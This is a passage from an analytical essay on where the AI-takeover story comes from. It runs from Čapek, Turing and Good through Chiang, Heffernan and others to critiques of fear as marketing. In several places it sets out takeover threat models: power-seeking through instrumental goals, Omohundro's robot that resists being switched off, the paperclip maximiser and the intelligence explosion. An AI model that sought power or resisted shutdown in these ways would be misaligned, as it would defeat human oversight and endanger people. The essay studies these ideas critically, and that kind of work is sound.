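*R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* is about labour from its first minutes. In the 1923 English version, the factory's general manager, Domin, sits in an office with placards advertising robots as the cheapest labour and dictates a letter confirming an order for 15,000 of them. He tells a visitor, Helena, that the best worker is the cheapest. The engineer who designed the robots noticed that people feel happy, play the piano and go for walks, none of which helps them to weave or count, so he left those traits out of the robots. Jordan, in *The Czech Play That Gave Us the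 Word ‘Robot’*, traces the word to *robota*, the forced labour of serfs.

The revolt has social causes too. Helena wants the robots to be more like human beings, so to please her a scientist secretly alters the formula for a few hundred of them, who become the ringleaders. The robots win easily because they far outnumber humans and people have been using them as soldiers. They spare only one man, Alquist, because he is a worker.

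The robots in Čapek's *R.U.R.* become dangerous by becoming more human. In a passage Jordan quotes, Radius, one of the altered robots, tells Helena that he wants to be "master over others". AI researchers argue that a misaligned machine could seek power without any such wish, because power is useful for achieving many other goals. *R.U.R.* is an obvious ancestor of the resentful machines in films, but it contains little of this argument from instrumental goals.

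Audiences argued about the play's meaning almost at once. The Spectator (1923) reported a debate in a full London theatre at which the writer G. K. Chesterton assumed that the play was about industry and capitalism. Čapek thought the critics were paying too much attention to the robots. According to *RUR*, an online guide to the play, he replied in the Saturday Review that he was "much more interested in men than in Robots".

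Čapek was blunter in a newspaper column of June 1935, which appeared in English in 1996 as *The Author of the Robots Defends Himself*. He had read about a Moscow film in which mechanical robots trample the world. He refused "with outright horror" any responsibility for the idea that machines could replace people, or that life, love or rebellion could awaken in their cogwheels. He wrote that his own robots were made by chemistry, and that he had created them as a protest against "the mechanical superstition of our times".

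The metaphorical reading has strong support from Čapek, who wrote the most famous early takeover story, meant something else by it, and was appalled that people took it literally. But the mechanical and chemical weapons of the First World War had horrified him, and he believed that people really were losing control of what they had invented, though he didn't think the inventions would take control for themselves. Jordan quotes him telling the Saturday Review that "[t]he product of the human brain has escaped the control of human hands".

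He ruled that out because he believed life is a mystery that no arrangement of cogwheels could contain. This philosophical claim could be wrong, and even if it is right, it does not exclude a machine that gains control without being alive or feeling rebellious.

Close readings of the play in English also need some care. Kinyon (1999) notes in *The Phenomenology of Robots* that American audiences first saw the play in Paul Selver's translation, which left out Damon, a character she considers central to the play's philosophical themes.

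### Turing's lecture

Turing knew *Erewhon*. Heffernan finds it in the bibliography of Turing's 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", and Turing referred to it again in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a lecture he gave to the '51 Society in Manchester in about 1951.

*Irony with a Point* (Gonçalves, 2023) reproduces the passage. Turing asks his audience to assume, for the sake of argument, that intelligent machines are a genuine possibility. He says that once they had started to think, they would probably soon outstrip "our feeble powers". They would not die, and they could sharpen their wits by talking to each other. He concludes that machines would eventually take control, an outcome he notes Butler had mentioned in *Erewhon*.

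Turing used Butler's novel *Erewhon* as an illustration, and his conclusion rests on the same premises without it. But his argument has a gap right next to where he mentions the novel. He gives reasons why machines would become cleverer than people, but no reason why cleverer machines would take control. A listener who knew the novel could fill the gap with its plot without noticing that a step was missing. Heffernan's suspicion is most convincing here. Researchers now use instrumental goals to supply the missing step, but Turing did not mention anything like them in this passage.

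Turing gave a similar warning, without mentioning the novel, in "Can Digital Computers Think?", a BBC talk broadcast on 15 May 1951. He said that if a machine could think, it might think more intelligently than people do. Even if people could keep it subservient, perhaps by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought they should feel greatly humbled as a species. He said pigs or rats might also supersede humans one day, but he judged the danger from machines to be much closer. He expected that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years. Gonçalves finds the same argument in Turing's work in every year from 1947 to 1951, so the argument does not depend on one literary reference.

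Heffernan and Gonçalves also disagree about how Turing read Butler. Heffernan describes Turing as an overly literal man who took a satire seriously. Gonçalves thinks Turing was writing his own satire, partly modeled on Butler, about people who might defend their status at the expense of independent thought. In the Manchester lecture, Turing predicted great opposition from intellectuals who were "afraid of being put out of a job". Gonçalves also believes that Turing sincerely thought such machines were possible. If so, the lecture both mocked the professional classes and made a real prediction, which means a takeover story can do both.

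### Good's intelligence explosion

Heffernan's other witness is Good (1966), who wrote that "[i]t is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". Her quotation begins with his claim that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention humanity need ever make. It leaves out the two sentences before that, which contain his reasoning:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human, however clever.
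2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind.

In the original, the claim about the last invention begins with "Thus" because it follows from these steps. Good then remarks that people seldom make the point outside science fiction. He is commenting on who had noticed the conclusion, and the argument doesn't depend on the comment. He also mentions a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one. Such a refusal is a possible obstacle to the explosion, so he can hardly have included the story as proof.

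He had also published earlier versions of the argument. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one. He thought the outcome might be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that it would be important to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings". Good (1962) argued that if engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, they could probably build one equal to a human baby for many times the price, and a "baby Newton" for only a little more. They could then educate it and ask it to design its successor. He does not appeal to fiction in either passage.

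Even if Good's argument is independent of fiction, it could still be weak. He wrote that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, but this depends on how much each machine can improve on the last. Suppose the first redesign adds 10 units of ability and each later one adds half as much as the one before. The total gain never reaches 20 units. If each later redesign instead adds twice as much, the first ten add more than 10,000 units. Good's three steps do not establish which pattern is closer to the truth. They also don't include a takeover, since he deals with control only in a proviso that the machine must be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control.

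Heffernan leaves out Good's argument, but people who take the risk seriously have also left out part of the record, in their case a literary source. Muehlhauser (2012) lists Turing's lecture and Good's 1959 report as early statements of the danger from AI, but ends his quotation from Turing with an ellipsis just before the reference to the novel *Erewhon*.

### Kubrick and his advisers

By the late 1960s scientists were advising on the fiction. According to Heffernan, Stanley Kubrick consulted Good and Marvin Minsky, co-founder of the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, for *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). In the film, the computer HAL 9000 kills almost all of a spaceship's crew.

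Kubrick considered HAL realistic. He said most advanced computer theorists believed that a machine that was more intelligent than a human and could learn from experience would inevitably develop emotions such as fear, love, hate and envy. Good's published argument does not depend on machines having emotions.

The studio sold the film as a forecast, promising that everything in it could happen within three decades. Companies including Boeing, Honeywell and General Electric supplied expertise and props in return for having their products on screen. IBM withdrew its support when it learned that the computer in the film commits murder. Kubrick's space consultants gave the film a technical accuracy that critics still praise. That accuracy may well have led audiences to trust the portrayal of HAL too, although expertise in spacecraft does not extend to the emotions of computers.

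HAL then became a goal for the people who build AI. Heffernan calls the character a "holy grail" for the industry, and quotes a researcher asking, fifty years after the film, whether anyone could now design a computer to match HAL's capabilities. This is evidence that fiction influenced the field, though mostly by shaping what researchers hoped to build. Omar Mubin and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted references to famous fictional robots in engineering papers. Of 121 mentions, 60 were utopian, 40 neutral and 21 dystopian. HAL had 15 of the 121 mentions, second only to the gentle robot WALL-E, and the Terminator had two. Engineers may avoid frightening comparisons in print, so the count is a poor guide to what they privately fear.

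Kubrick later planned a very different film about intelligent machines, and again invited AI researchers to advise him. By the 1980s the field was heading into a slump, and Minsky was warning of its collapse. Kubrick insisted the new project was a fairy tale and wanted to call it *Pinocchio*. After Kubrick's death, Steven Spielberg finished it as *A.I. Artificial Intelligence* (2001). In the film, rising seas have drowned the world's coastal cities, a company sells robot children, and one of these robots believes a fairy can turn him into a real boy. Heffernan suggests the film could be a comment on an industry that, like the robot boy, can't tell fact from fiction. She also wonders whether Kubrick had grown sceptical of what the scientists told him. He may have, but his doubts would be no better evidence about machines than his earlier enthusiasm was.

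### Why fictional machines resemble people

These are a few famous works, and a critic who chooses them can choose the pattern. Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal took a broader approach in 2019 by surveying about 300 narratives about AI. They sorted them into four hopes, each with a matching fear:

| Hope | Fear |
|---|---|
| Much longer life | Losing one's humanity |
| Freedom from work | Becoming obsolete |
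| Having one's desires met | People no longer needing each other |
| Power over others | The machines rising up |

In this scheme, the takeover story expresses the fear that comes with a wish to dominate. People want a powerful servant and then worry about what it could do to them.

Heffernan objects that such broad categories lose the history of each work, and that the survey mixes fictional and non-fictional narratives without acknowledging how they differ. The second objection would be decisive if anyone used the survey to estimate risk, because a screenplay should not count in the same way as an engineer's argument. Writers also borrow plots from each other, so 300 similar stories should not be counted as independent judgements. The objection matters less for Cave and Dihal's purpose. They wanted to know how ideas about AI affect its development and regulation, and a film can influence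 a legislator as much as a technical report can.

Isabella Hermann, a political scientist who studies science fiction, argues in HIIG's *Terminator won't save us* (2018) that science fiction films are about human beings, which would explain why their machines are so often powerful and humanlike. In her reading, the humanoid robot stands for outsiders and marginalised people, or for the old fear that people's creations will destroy them. She reads *Ex Machina*, in which a robot woman escapes from her maker, as a story of feminist emancipation. To serve such stories, she writes, AI "must become almighty, magical or mystical".

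Hermann (2024), in *AI, science (fiction) and the need for a human-centric approach in academia*, points out that people run the world government in Aldous Huxley's novel *Brave New World*, while an AI system called Indra runs it in the 2020 television version. Hermann expects that a new film of Franz Kafka's *The Trial* would also turn its impenetrable court into an AI. In both cases AI replaces human officials, which is strong evidence that it can serve as a metaphor for unaccountable power. Hermann accepts that the same fiction can also express real fears about technology that nobody controls.

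If she is right about what drama needs, films show a biased sample of possible machines. A paperclip maximiser has no grudge and no reason to make a speech, so it is a poor villain. Screenwriters will prefer proud or vengeful machines whatever real ones are like. Anyone whose picture of AI comes from films should discount the machines' hatred and longing for freedom. Drama's needs do not explain why researchers describe an indifferent machine, which is much harder to put on screen.

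In 2018 Hermann also wrote that real AI was just a technical tool, useful for jobs such as translation, logistics and detecting cancer. Newer systems have made that claim about machines look dated, but they could not do the same to her reading of *Ex Machina*.

### What a fictional origin can settle

Heffernan applies her argument to present-day warnings as well as to Turing and Good. She describes the Center for AI Safety's May 2023 open letter as a warning that a superintelligent AI might evolve, outsmart humans and turn against them. In the letter's single sentence, which Hermann quotes in part, the signatories said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. They did not mention evolution or a machine turning on anybody, so Heffernan added that plot herself. She also quotes a list of dangers from the center's website, including AI systems that pursue flawed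 objectives, seek power or resist being shut down. Films have used all of these, but researchers can test for them without drawing on films.

Her complaint about evidence is harder to answer. Climate scientists have spent decades collecting measurements, she writes, whereas in AI "fiction often stands in place of any proof". Turing and Good had no intelligent machines to measure, so they relied on reasoning from assumptions rather than on fiction. But a forecast without measurements is weak, and theirs would be just as weak if neither man had ever read a novel. Her objection is a reason to look at what researchers have measured since.

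Rejecting the forecast because of its literary origins would be the genetic fallacy, and *2001* provides a counterexample. Heffernan reports that Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote the script with Kubrick, named a fictional account of space travel in a 1931 book as a major influence on his life. Novelists had been writing about trips to the Moon for much longer than that. Astronauts landed there the year after the film came out. The studio had allowed three decades for everything else in the film, and they passed without a HAL. Both ideas had a long history in fiction, and a critic who knew only that history could not have predicted which would come true first. Engineers had much better grounds for predicting the landing because they could test the rockets.

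## Arguments that the story expresses its tellers' values and interests

The story's literary origins can't explain why one person fears an AI takeover and another, who has seen the same films, laughs at it. Social scientists have a general theory about such differences, while critics of the takeover story make more specific claims about capitalism, guilt, religion and money.

### How groups choose what to fear

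In *Risk and Culture* (1982), the anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky observed that nobody can worry about every danger at once. They argued that each group selects the dangers that support its way of life, often because it can blame them on people it already distrusts. They gave the example of the Lele of what was then Zaire, who suffered from many tropical diseases but worried most about lightning, barrenness and bronchitis, and often blamed a powerful elder for them. Douglas and Wildavsky analysed American fears of pollution and nuclear power in the same way. They thought small campaigning groups that prized equality held together partly by dwelling on dangers they could blame on business and government.

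Lightning does kill people, though, and a group can have self-serving reasons for worrying about a real danger. Douglas made this point in a later book, *Risk and Blame* (1992), where she called the dangers "only too horribly real" and said that her subject was how people politicise them. Her theory supports the weak claim that takeover stories express values, but it does not support the further conclusion that a danger is imaginary because fearing it suits the people who tell the story.

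The legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues later turned the theory into questionnaires that asked people how far they agreed with statements about equality, authority and individual freedom. They used the answers to place each person on two scales, from hierarchical to egalitarian and from individualist to communitarian. They then compared these positions with how dangerous each person thought things like nuclear power and climate change were. In 2009 they published an experiment on nanotechnology, which most Americans knew little about. People who received no information about it had similar opinions of it, whatever their worldviews. Among those who read the same balanced summary of its risks and benefits, opinions differed in the ways expected from their worldviews.

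Worldview usually explains little of the variation in how people rate risks. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg reviewed surveys based on the original theory and found that worldview usually accounted for about 5% to 10% of it. That corresponds to a correlation of roughly 0.2 to 0.3, so knowing someone's worldview would only slightly improve a guess about their fears. Kahan's scales tend to do better on subjects that political parties already fight over. None of these figures concerns AI takeover, and even a perfect correlation would not measure the danger itself, just as Americans' politics is a good guide to whether they worry about global warming but not to how much the planet is warming.

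### Capitalism in the form of a machine

The claim about capitalism starts from the paperclip maximiser, which Bostrom introduced in a 2003 paper on the ethics of advanced AI. The machine ranks every possible future by the number of paperclips in it. It may understand that its makers would be horrified to be turned into paperclips, but their horror does not affect the ranking.

The silly goal makes the example memorable but isn't essential. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* (Giuliano, 2020) quotes the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro's 2008 argument that even a chess-playing robot would resist being switched off and try to acquire resources unless its designers took special precautions.

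In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, the science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) discussed Elon Musk's version of the story, in which an AI given the job of picking strawberries covers the whole planet with strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that most people find this absurd, and he asked why a surprising number of technologists believed it. He suggested that they were used to companies that behave this way, since a start-up pursues one goal, ignores the damage and tries to grow exponentially until it has destroyed its competitors. When Uber wanted more drivers with new cars, it persuaded people with bad credit to take out car loans and deducted the payments from their earnings. People who doubt that anyone would give an AI so much autonomy are told that the idea of an off switch doesn't apply. Chiang recognised in this reply the libertarian attitude of entrepreneurs who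 ask only who is going to stop them.

Chiang used to find it odd that a machine clever enough to solve any problem never considered whether its plan was a good idea. He called this ability insight and argued that corporations lack it too. The people who run them may have it, but the market doesn't reward them for using it. He concluded that Silicon Valley had "unconsciously created a devil in their own image".

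Chiang thinks technologists have projected onto AI their own habit of pursuing a target without caring who gets hurt, so his criticism applies to the indifferent machine that researchers describe as well as the vengeful one in films.

Chiang's point about insight is weaker. He says that a superintelligent AI ought to realise that covering the planet in strawberry fields is not in its own interest or anyone else's. But a system would need a standard to judge its plan, and if its only standard were the number of strawberries, the plan would pass. Chiang assumes that great intelligence brings good sense about what is worth doing. It might, but the people he criticises assume that it need not, and he gives no argument against them.

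### Alexander's reply to Chiang

Scott Alexander answered him in a 2018 post on his blog Slate Star Codex, *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepted the comparison and extended it. He wrote that evolution, capitalism and politics are all optimisation processes, and that each relentlessly favours whatever scores well on a single measure, such as offspring, money or votes. Everyone who works at Facebook knows that people enjoy seeing their friends in person, but the company has no incentive to act on this. A superintelligence might likewise know what people value and not care.

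Alexander objected that pointing out a resemblance can't refute anything. Calling the Pentagon's budget a black hole doesn't show that astronomers are wrong about black holes. He thought Chiang's argument was even weaker, because machines and companies resemble each other by sharing a mechanism. A fusion power station would share a mechanism with a star, and nobody concludes from this that fusion power is impossible. If anything, the resemblance supports the literal reading, because if one kind of human creation already pursues its target at everyone else's expense, as Chiang believes, it is easier to believe that another kind could.

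Alexander's next argument was that people can allege projection about any belief. To show how easy it is, he accused Einstein of imagining stars that suck up everything around them because superstar physicists suck up university funding, and Watson and Crick of imagining a molecule made of two intertwined strands because they worked closely together. Alexander, a psychiatrist, also gave a serious example. A patient says that her husband hates their children, a clumsy therapist suggests that the hatred is really her own, and the husband turns out to be abusing the children.

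The columnist Neil Steinberg, in *Dear AI — so how, exactly, are you going to kill us?*, came across a resemblance of this kind when he asked Google's Gemini chatbot how AI might kill everyone. Its answer described a machine that "lacks human empathy or moral context". Steinberg remarked that this was a neat summary of current politics, a comparison that can be accurate without being evidence about machines.

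Finally, Alexander denied that the idea came from Silicon Valley. He traced it to Bostrom at Oxford and to Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), who he thought was living in Chicago at the time. The philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Stephen Hawking endorsed it before the technology billionaires did. One part of the idea, that a machine is indifferent to where it is heading, is much older. In an 1879 passage about consciousness that Giuliano reproduces, the philosopher William James remarked that a railway engine heads for an open drawbridge "as cheerfully as to any other destination".

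Alexander simplifies the recent history. Heffernan reports that until 1998 Bostrom was one of the extropians, a small movement of technology enthusiasts who hoped for immortality, and that his Oxford institute later received money from Musk and from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Silicon Valley's money helped spread the story, even though Silicon Valley didn't invent it. That is enough for cultural theory to apply, because Douglas and Wildavsky were explaining which dangers a group adopts, no matter who described them first.

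Some readers thought Alexander had missed the point. The Slate Star Codex commenter komponisto wrote that Chiang's real subject was capitalism, which Chiang thought dangerous for the same reasons that billionaires give for fearing AI. This parallel would count against the danger of AI only if capitalism were harmless, and Chiang believes it is harmful. Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization* also read the essay this way, and its headline named predatory capitalism as the destroyer. Another commenter proposed that everyone should be friends and worry about both AI and capitalism.

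This rejoinder defends most of the essay but not all of it. Chiang wrote that the fears were "probably genuine" but that this "doesn't mean they reflect a real threat". He was not worried by AlphaGo Zero, a program that had become the world's best Go player by playing against itself, partly because engineers were still a long way from building a robot that could walk into a kitchen and scramble some eggs. Whether that argument is right depends on what machines can do.

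He also argued that superintelligence is so poorly defined that it could just as well be a benevolent genie, or a mathematician working only on theorems no human can understand. One of Alexander's commenters replied that if superintelligence could take any of a billion forms, only a lack of imagination would lead someone to think most of them safe. Another pointed out that a mathematician who cared only about theorems might want human atoms for a bigger brain. A third added that a harmless machine in one laboratory would not stop somebody else from building a dangerous one. These replies are good reasons not to be reassured by the vague definition, but they don't show that the danger is large, since nobody knows how to count the possible forms or say which ones engineers are likely to build.

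In a later interview, excerpted in *Ted Chiang: Fears of Technology Are Fears of Capitalism*, Chiang said that most fears about AI are really fears about how capitalism will use technology against people. This is convincing for many fears. Someone afraid of losing a job to a machine, for example, is mostly afraid of what an employer will do. His claim fits the fear of an AI takeover badly, because the owners lose control too. In the paperclip maximiser scenario, the AI kills its owners along with everyone else.

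Capitalism could still be part of the cause. The Slate Star Codex commenter yodelyak argued that the most likely builders of a self-improving AI are corporations that care almost entirely about money, so reforming them is one way to reduce the danger. In Scientific American's *Silicon Valley reads a lot of science fiction*, the historian Jill Lepore asks a related question that films about robot overlords skip, which is how the robots got so much power and who gave it to them. Writers of serious scenarios need to answer her, since somebody has to connect the system to the factory, the bank or the army, and competition between companies is a plausible reason for doing it too soon.

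### Displaced guilt

Heffernan attributes belief in rogue machines among people in the AI industry to displacement, an unconscious defence in which the mind substitutes a new object for one it can't bear to acknowledge. She argues that the industry consumes enormous resources and damages both society and the environment, and that its leaders can't admit they are responsible, so they imagine that the threat comes from the machines. She applies this explanation only to true believers and treats cynical motives separately.

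Heffernan's main example is Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who won a Nobel Prize for his work on AI and left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the technology's dangers. He told CNN that a much smarter AI would be very good at manipulation because it would have learned that from people, and that there are very few examples of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one. Heffernan says the industry fears that machines will treat people as people have treated mountain gorillas. In her view, one might conclude from this that humans should stop wiping out other species, but Hinton instead takes violence and manipulation as signs of advanced intelligence and projects them onto machines. She adds that venture capitalists put billions into AI while proven remedies for the climate crisis, such as heat pumps, bicycles and electric trains, were short of funding.

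The comparison with gorillas doesn't depend on violence, however. People have endangered gorillas partly by clearing forests for farms, usually without ill will, so the comparison is a fair example of harm through indifference. A better objection is that humans are a single case. They evolved by competing for food and mates, so they may be a poor guide to a machine that didn't.

Displacement is also very hard to test. If a researcher denies feeling guilty about the industry's use of energy, a believer in the theory can treat the denial as a symptom. One possible check is to look at people who had nothing to feel guilty about. Turing and Good wrote before AI data centres existed, and both thought controlling intelligent machines might be a problem.

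If Heffernan is right about the guilt, that is a reason to trust the industry less and worry more about its products. An industry that does serious damage and can't admit it would probably be careless with a much more powerful machine too.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue?*, suggest a milder possibility, that takeover is a comfortable thing to worry about. They borrow the term "wishful worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with the agonies of the present. They searched two academic databases for work on AI and existential risk, meaning risk to humanity's survival or long-term future, screened 188 articles and analysed 81. They found many bold claims with little support, and authors who often credited future machines with human mental states. One author expected AI to develop motivations as it became aware of its "own mortality". The criticism is fair,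 because the argument from instrumental goals doesn't require a machine to fear death or even to know about it. But Bareis and colleagues left out books, blogs and commentaries, which they acknowledge dominate the debate. Their review is therefore good evidence that much of the academic literature is weak, but weaker evidence about the best arguments.

### Apocalypse and salvation

Other critics say the story follows a religious plot. In this plot, a superior being will soon arrive and either destroy humanity or free it from death and want, and the few people who have read the signs must warn everyone else.

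Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion, developed the comparison in a 2008 article and a later book, both called *Apocalyptic AI*. He studied writers such as the roboticist Hans Moravec and the inventor Ray Kurzweil alongside ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. Both groups felt alienated from a flawed world, expected a perfect one to replace it, and hoped to enter it in new bodies, which for Moravec and Kurzweil meant transferring their minds to machines. The anthropologist Beth Singler, who has done fieldwork among transhumanists and people who expect superintelligence, describes despair among them as well as hope. Grba (2025), in *Insidious Imaginaries*, repeats an old joke by critics who call the singularity "the rapture of the geeks". The singularity is the point at which progress is supposed to become so fast that humans and machines merge.

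The religious parallels Geraci draws apply mainly to the hopeful story, in which people live forever. They fit a takeover that kills everyone less well, because it has no heaven and no elect. But they also apply when people believe that superintelligence will bring paradise if its makers get it right and extinction if they don't.

Giuliano concludes that myth and religion reveal some very old motives behind AI research, and that fiction has changed how likely people think various futures are. Giuliano sees both as reasons to discuss the technology's direction more seriously, and warns that it is misleading to speak of AI researchers, or even transhumanists, as if they all believed the same thing.

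Others use the comparison to dismiss the forecast. An essay published by the Social Science Research Council sets AI doom beside Wikipedia's list of more than 200 predicted dates for the apocalypse. That record justifies some initial scepticism, but dates worked out from scripture failed because scripture is a bad way to predict dates, and their failure has no bearing on a forecast made by another method.

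The religious reading is most useful when it leads a critic to look for a step that people have taken on faith. Kurzweil argued that progress is accelerating, citing as evidence that the great landmarks of evolution and technology have come at shorter and shorter intervals. Giuliano cites a parody by the blogger HP LaLancette, who picked different landmarks. In the parody, life appeared 10 billion years after the Big Bang, the digestive tract 2.75 billion years after that, and the sphincter only 575 million years later, so the whole universe will eventually turn into a giant toilet brush. The parody exposes a real flaw in Kurzweil's argument, because whoever chooses the landmarks also chooses the trend. This objection would apply equally if an atheist made the argument.

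### Fear as a sales pitch

In *The Myth Of AI*, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier also compares AI with religion, but because he thinks the "religious idea of AI" has much the same economic effect as religion. Other critics also look for a financial motive, and they have to explain why a company would want to frighten its customers.

The linguist Emily Bender argues that saying a product could end the world makes it sound extremely powerful. In comments to the BBC quoted in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026), she called such warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power". She also thinks they draw attention away from environmental destruction and the exploitation of workers.

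Philip Ball argues that society has let the industry set the terms of the debate. He says Silicon Valley has exploited a long tradition of stories about intelligent machines, and the fact that most politicians and commentators can't question what technologists tell them. It has cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, which implies that AI is dangerous because geniuses made it. Ball thinks the industry now seems to believe this itself, so he isn't accusing everyone of lying. He objects to the framing more than to the numbers, and quotes Bender's complaint about "how expertise is being constructed in this news cycle". According to the summary of his earlier article, *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (Ball, 2026), most predictions by people who work in AI have been wrong, and working in the industry makes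 them less reliable commentators.

A poor record of prediction is a good reason not to accept someone's 10% estimate on trust. But people who build a machine also learn how it behaves, and being paid to build it doesn't erase that knowledge. If aircraft engineers said their own aircraft was unsafe, most passengers would listen, because the engineers normally have a financial interest in saying the opposite. Bender and Ball need to show that AI is an exception, where frightening people is profitable.

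*Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) suggests how the takeover story might be profitable. "Deep hype" consists of promises about a future so distant and vague that nobody can check them now, so it keeps investors interested for much longer than ordinary hype, which fades when a product disappoints. A company can keep revising what it meant by general intelligence, which it could not do if it had promised a new insulin. Investors who claim to be protecting humanity's future can also present a reckless gamble as a duty. This account fits promises of abundance better than threats of extinction, since investors would earn nothing if humanity died out. It fits best when a company warns of the danger and also offers protection from it, arguing that a responsible firm should build general intelligence first.

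People can also believe in the danger and still profit from it. In *The AI Con*, quoted by Religion News Service, Bender and Alex Hanna find it strange that nearly all those who fear AI doom think developing AI is a net good, and that many have built careers on it. The philosopher Carissa Véliz offers a partial explanation in The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026). She says executives with fortunes and bunkers may think they are safer than they are, while the people who carry most of the risk have no say in the decisions. She compares the executives to bankers before the 2008 crash. Véliz suspects that the forecasts are a marketing strategy for some people, "at least in part", but she also mentions emotional intelligence, historical perspective and appetite for risk.

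The warnings have also led to proposals that would cost the companies a great deal. In 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in training AI. Bareis and colleagues describe a California bill, SB 1047, which the Center for AI Safety helped draft. It would have set up an oversight board, required safety tests and made large companies legally liable, but the governor vetoed it. MIRI wants an international "off switch" for superintelligence development, which would end the most ambitious part of the companies' business.

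A marketing department would not ask for legal restrictions on its own company. A cynic can reply that a company may enjoy the publicity from takeover warnings while lobbying against the restrictions, or may welcome rules that its smaller rivals can't afford to follow. Both happen in other industries, but accusing a particular company of either requires evidence of what it told legislators and spent on lobbying.

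Many of the warnings come from outside the companies. Hawking was not selling AI, and neither was Bostrom when he published *Superintelligence* in 2014. Hinton had left Google three years before he told the BBC in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". Christiano had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and safely, but according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026), he now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control very soon.

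Outsiders have interests too. Authors sell books, institutes need donors, and Christiano was joining OpenAI when he gave his warning. Still, their interests differ from a company's, and agreement between people with different interests is better evidence than agreement between colleagues. The evidence would be stronger if they had reached their conclusions independently, but many of them have read one another's work.

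### The values in rival stories

Critics of the takeover story also have values and interests. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three rival "imaginaries" of AI risk, which are shared pictures of the future that guide policy. It uses one text for each camp. A statement by MIRI represents people who fear extinction, and a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen represents accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible. The research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) represents critics concerned with present harms such as surveillance, racial bias and the exploitation of labour. The paper examines each text's view of the future, society, science and who can change the outcome.

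| | MIRI | Andreessen | DAIR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The future | Catastrophe unless governments act | Abundance through faster growth | Technology that serves marginalised communities |
| Society and values | Safety and survival | Markets, ambition and achievement | Solidarity, care and shared power |
| Science and technology | Liable to escape human control | The source of material and moral progress | Never neutral, and sometimes better left unbuilt |
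| Who can change the outcome | Governments acting together | Entrepreneurs free of regulation | Communities organising from below |

Oldenburg and Papyshev use only one text per camp, so their study is more an illustration than a survey. They also chose the three camps in advance, so they can't show that there are no others.

They conclude that all three texts are deterministic because each presents the future as fixed unless people adopt its own remedy. This is too harsh, since a claim like "the bridge will collapse unless someone repairs it" is a conditional forecast and may be true. MIRI's statement has this form, and DAIR insists that people can refuse to build harmful systems. The criticism is stronger against each camp's belief that only its own remedy will work.

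It is hard to use values as a test of truth, because DAIR's concern for people harmed by technology expresses its values as clearly as MIRI's fear of extinction expresses MIRI's. If that were reason enough to dismiss the danger of a takeover, it would also be reason to dismiss surveillance and racial bias, and few of the critics would accept that.

Andreessen's manifesto also shows that the metaphorical reading has commercial uses. Andreessen, a founding partner of one of the wealthiest venture capital firms, associates cautious people with outdated stories such as *Frankenstein* and *The Terminator*. Treating danger as a film plot is convenient for an investor who opposes regulation. Bender's suspicion of people who profit from a story should extend to him, though his profits don't prove him wrong, just as Anthropic's don't prove Hubinger wrong.

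To explain a belief by its holders' interests, critics must first identify who holds it, and they disagree about who is telling the takeover story. Bareis and colleagues call Andreessen an accelerationist, but they also trace his views to longtermism, the philosophy that gives priority to the far future, and say that his ties to Vice President JD Vance helped put existential risk at the centre of American policy. Oldenburg and Papyshev place him in the opposite camp. His manifesto supports their reading, since he describes talk of existential risk there as an obstacle to progress.

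Values can also enter a risk estimate through a definition. According to Grba, Bostrom's 2002 essay on existential risks includes both extinction and a future in which people live sustainably and fairly on Earth but make no major technological progress, which puts that future in the same category as nuclear holocaust. Someone who would be content with such a life could agree with Bostrom about every fact and still report a much lower risk. Forecasters can avoid this problem by defining the outcome, as the six tests require.

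Oldenburg and Papyshev themselves want governments to learn from observed harms, run small trials and treat worst-case scenarios as hypotheses to test. They point out that nuclear regulators improved their rules after accidents such as Three Mile Island. They acknowledge that a takeover might leave no second chance, but reply that most AI failures so far have been gradual and visible, so regulators could correct mistakes before the stakes became too high. They leave open whether failures of much more capable systems will also be gradual and visible, which is a question about the machines themselves.

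## Experiments on how stories change judgements of risk

Critics who think the takeover story benefits the people who tell it usually assume that it also influences its audience. Bender, for example, thinks that warnings of extinction draw attention away from the harm AI already does. Psychologists can test such claims about readers by giving people different texts and comparing their answers to the same questions.

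### Adding detail to a forecast

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, report an experiment on 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other group estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that the two countries would suspend relations. Both groups answered on a nine-point scale from less than 0.01% to 50% or more.

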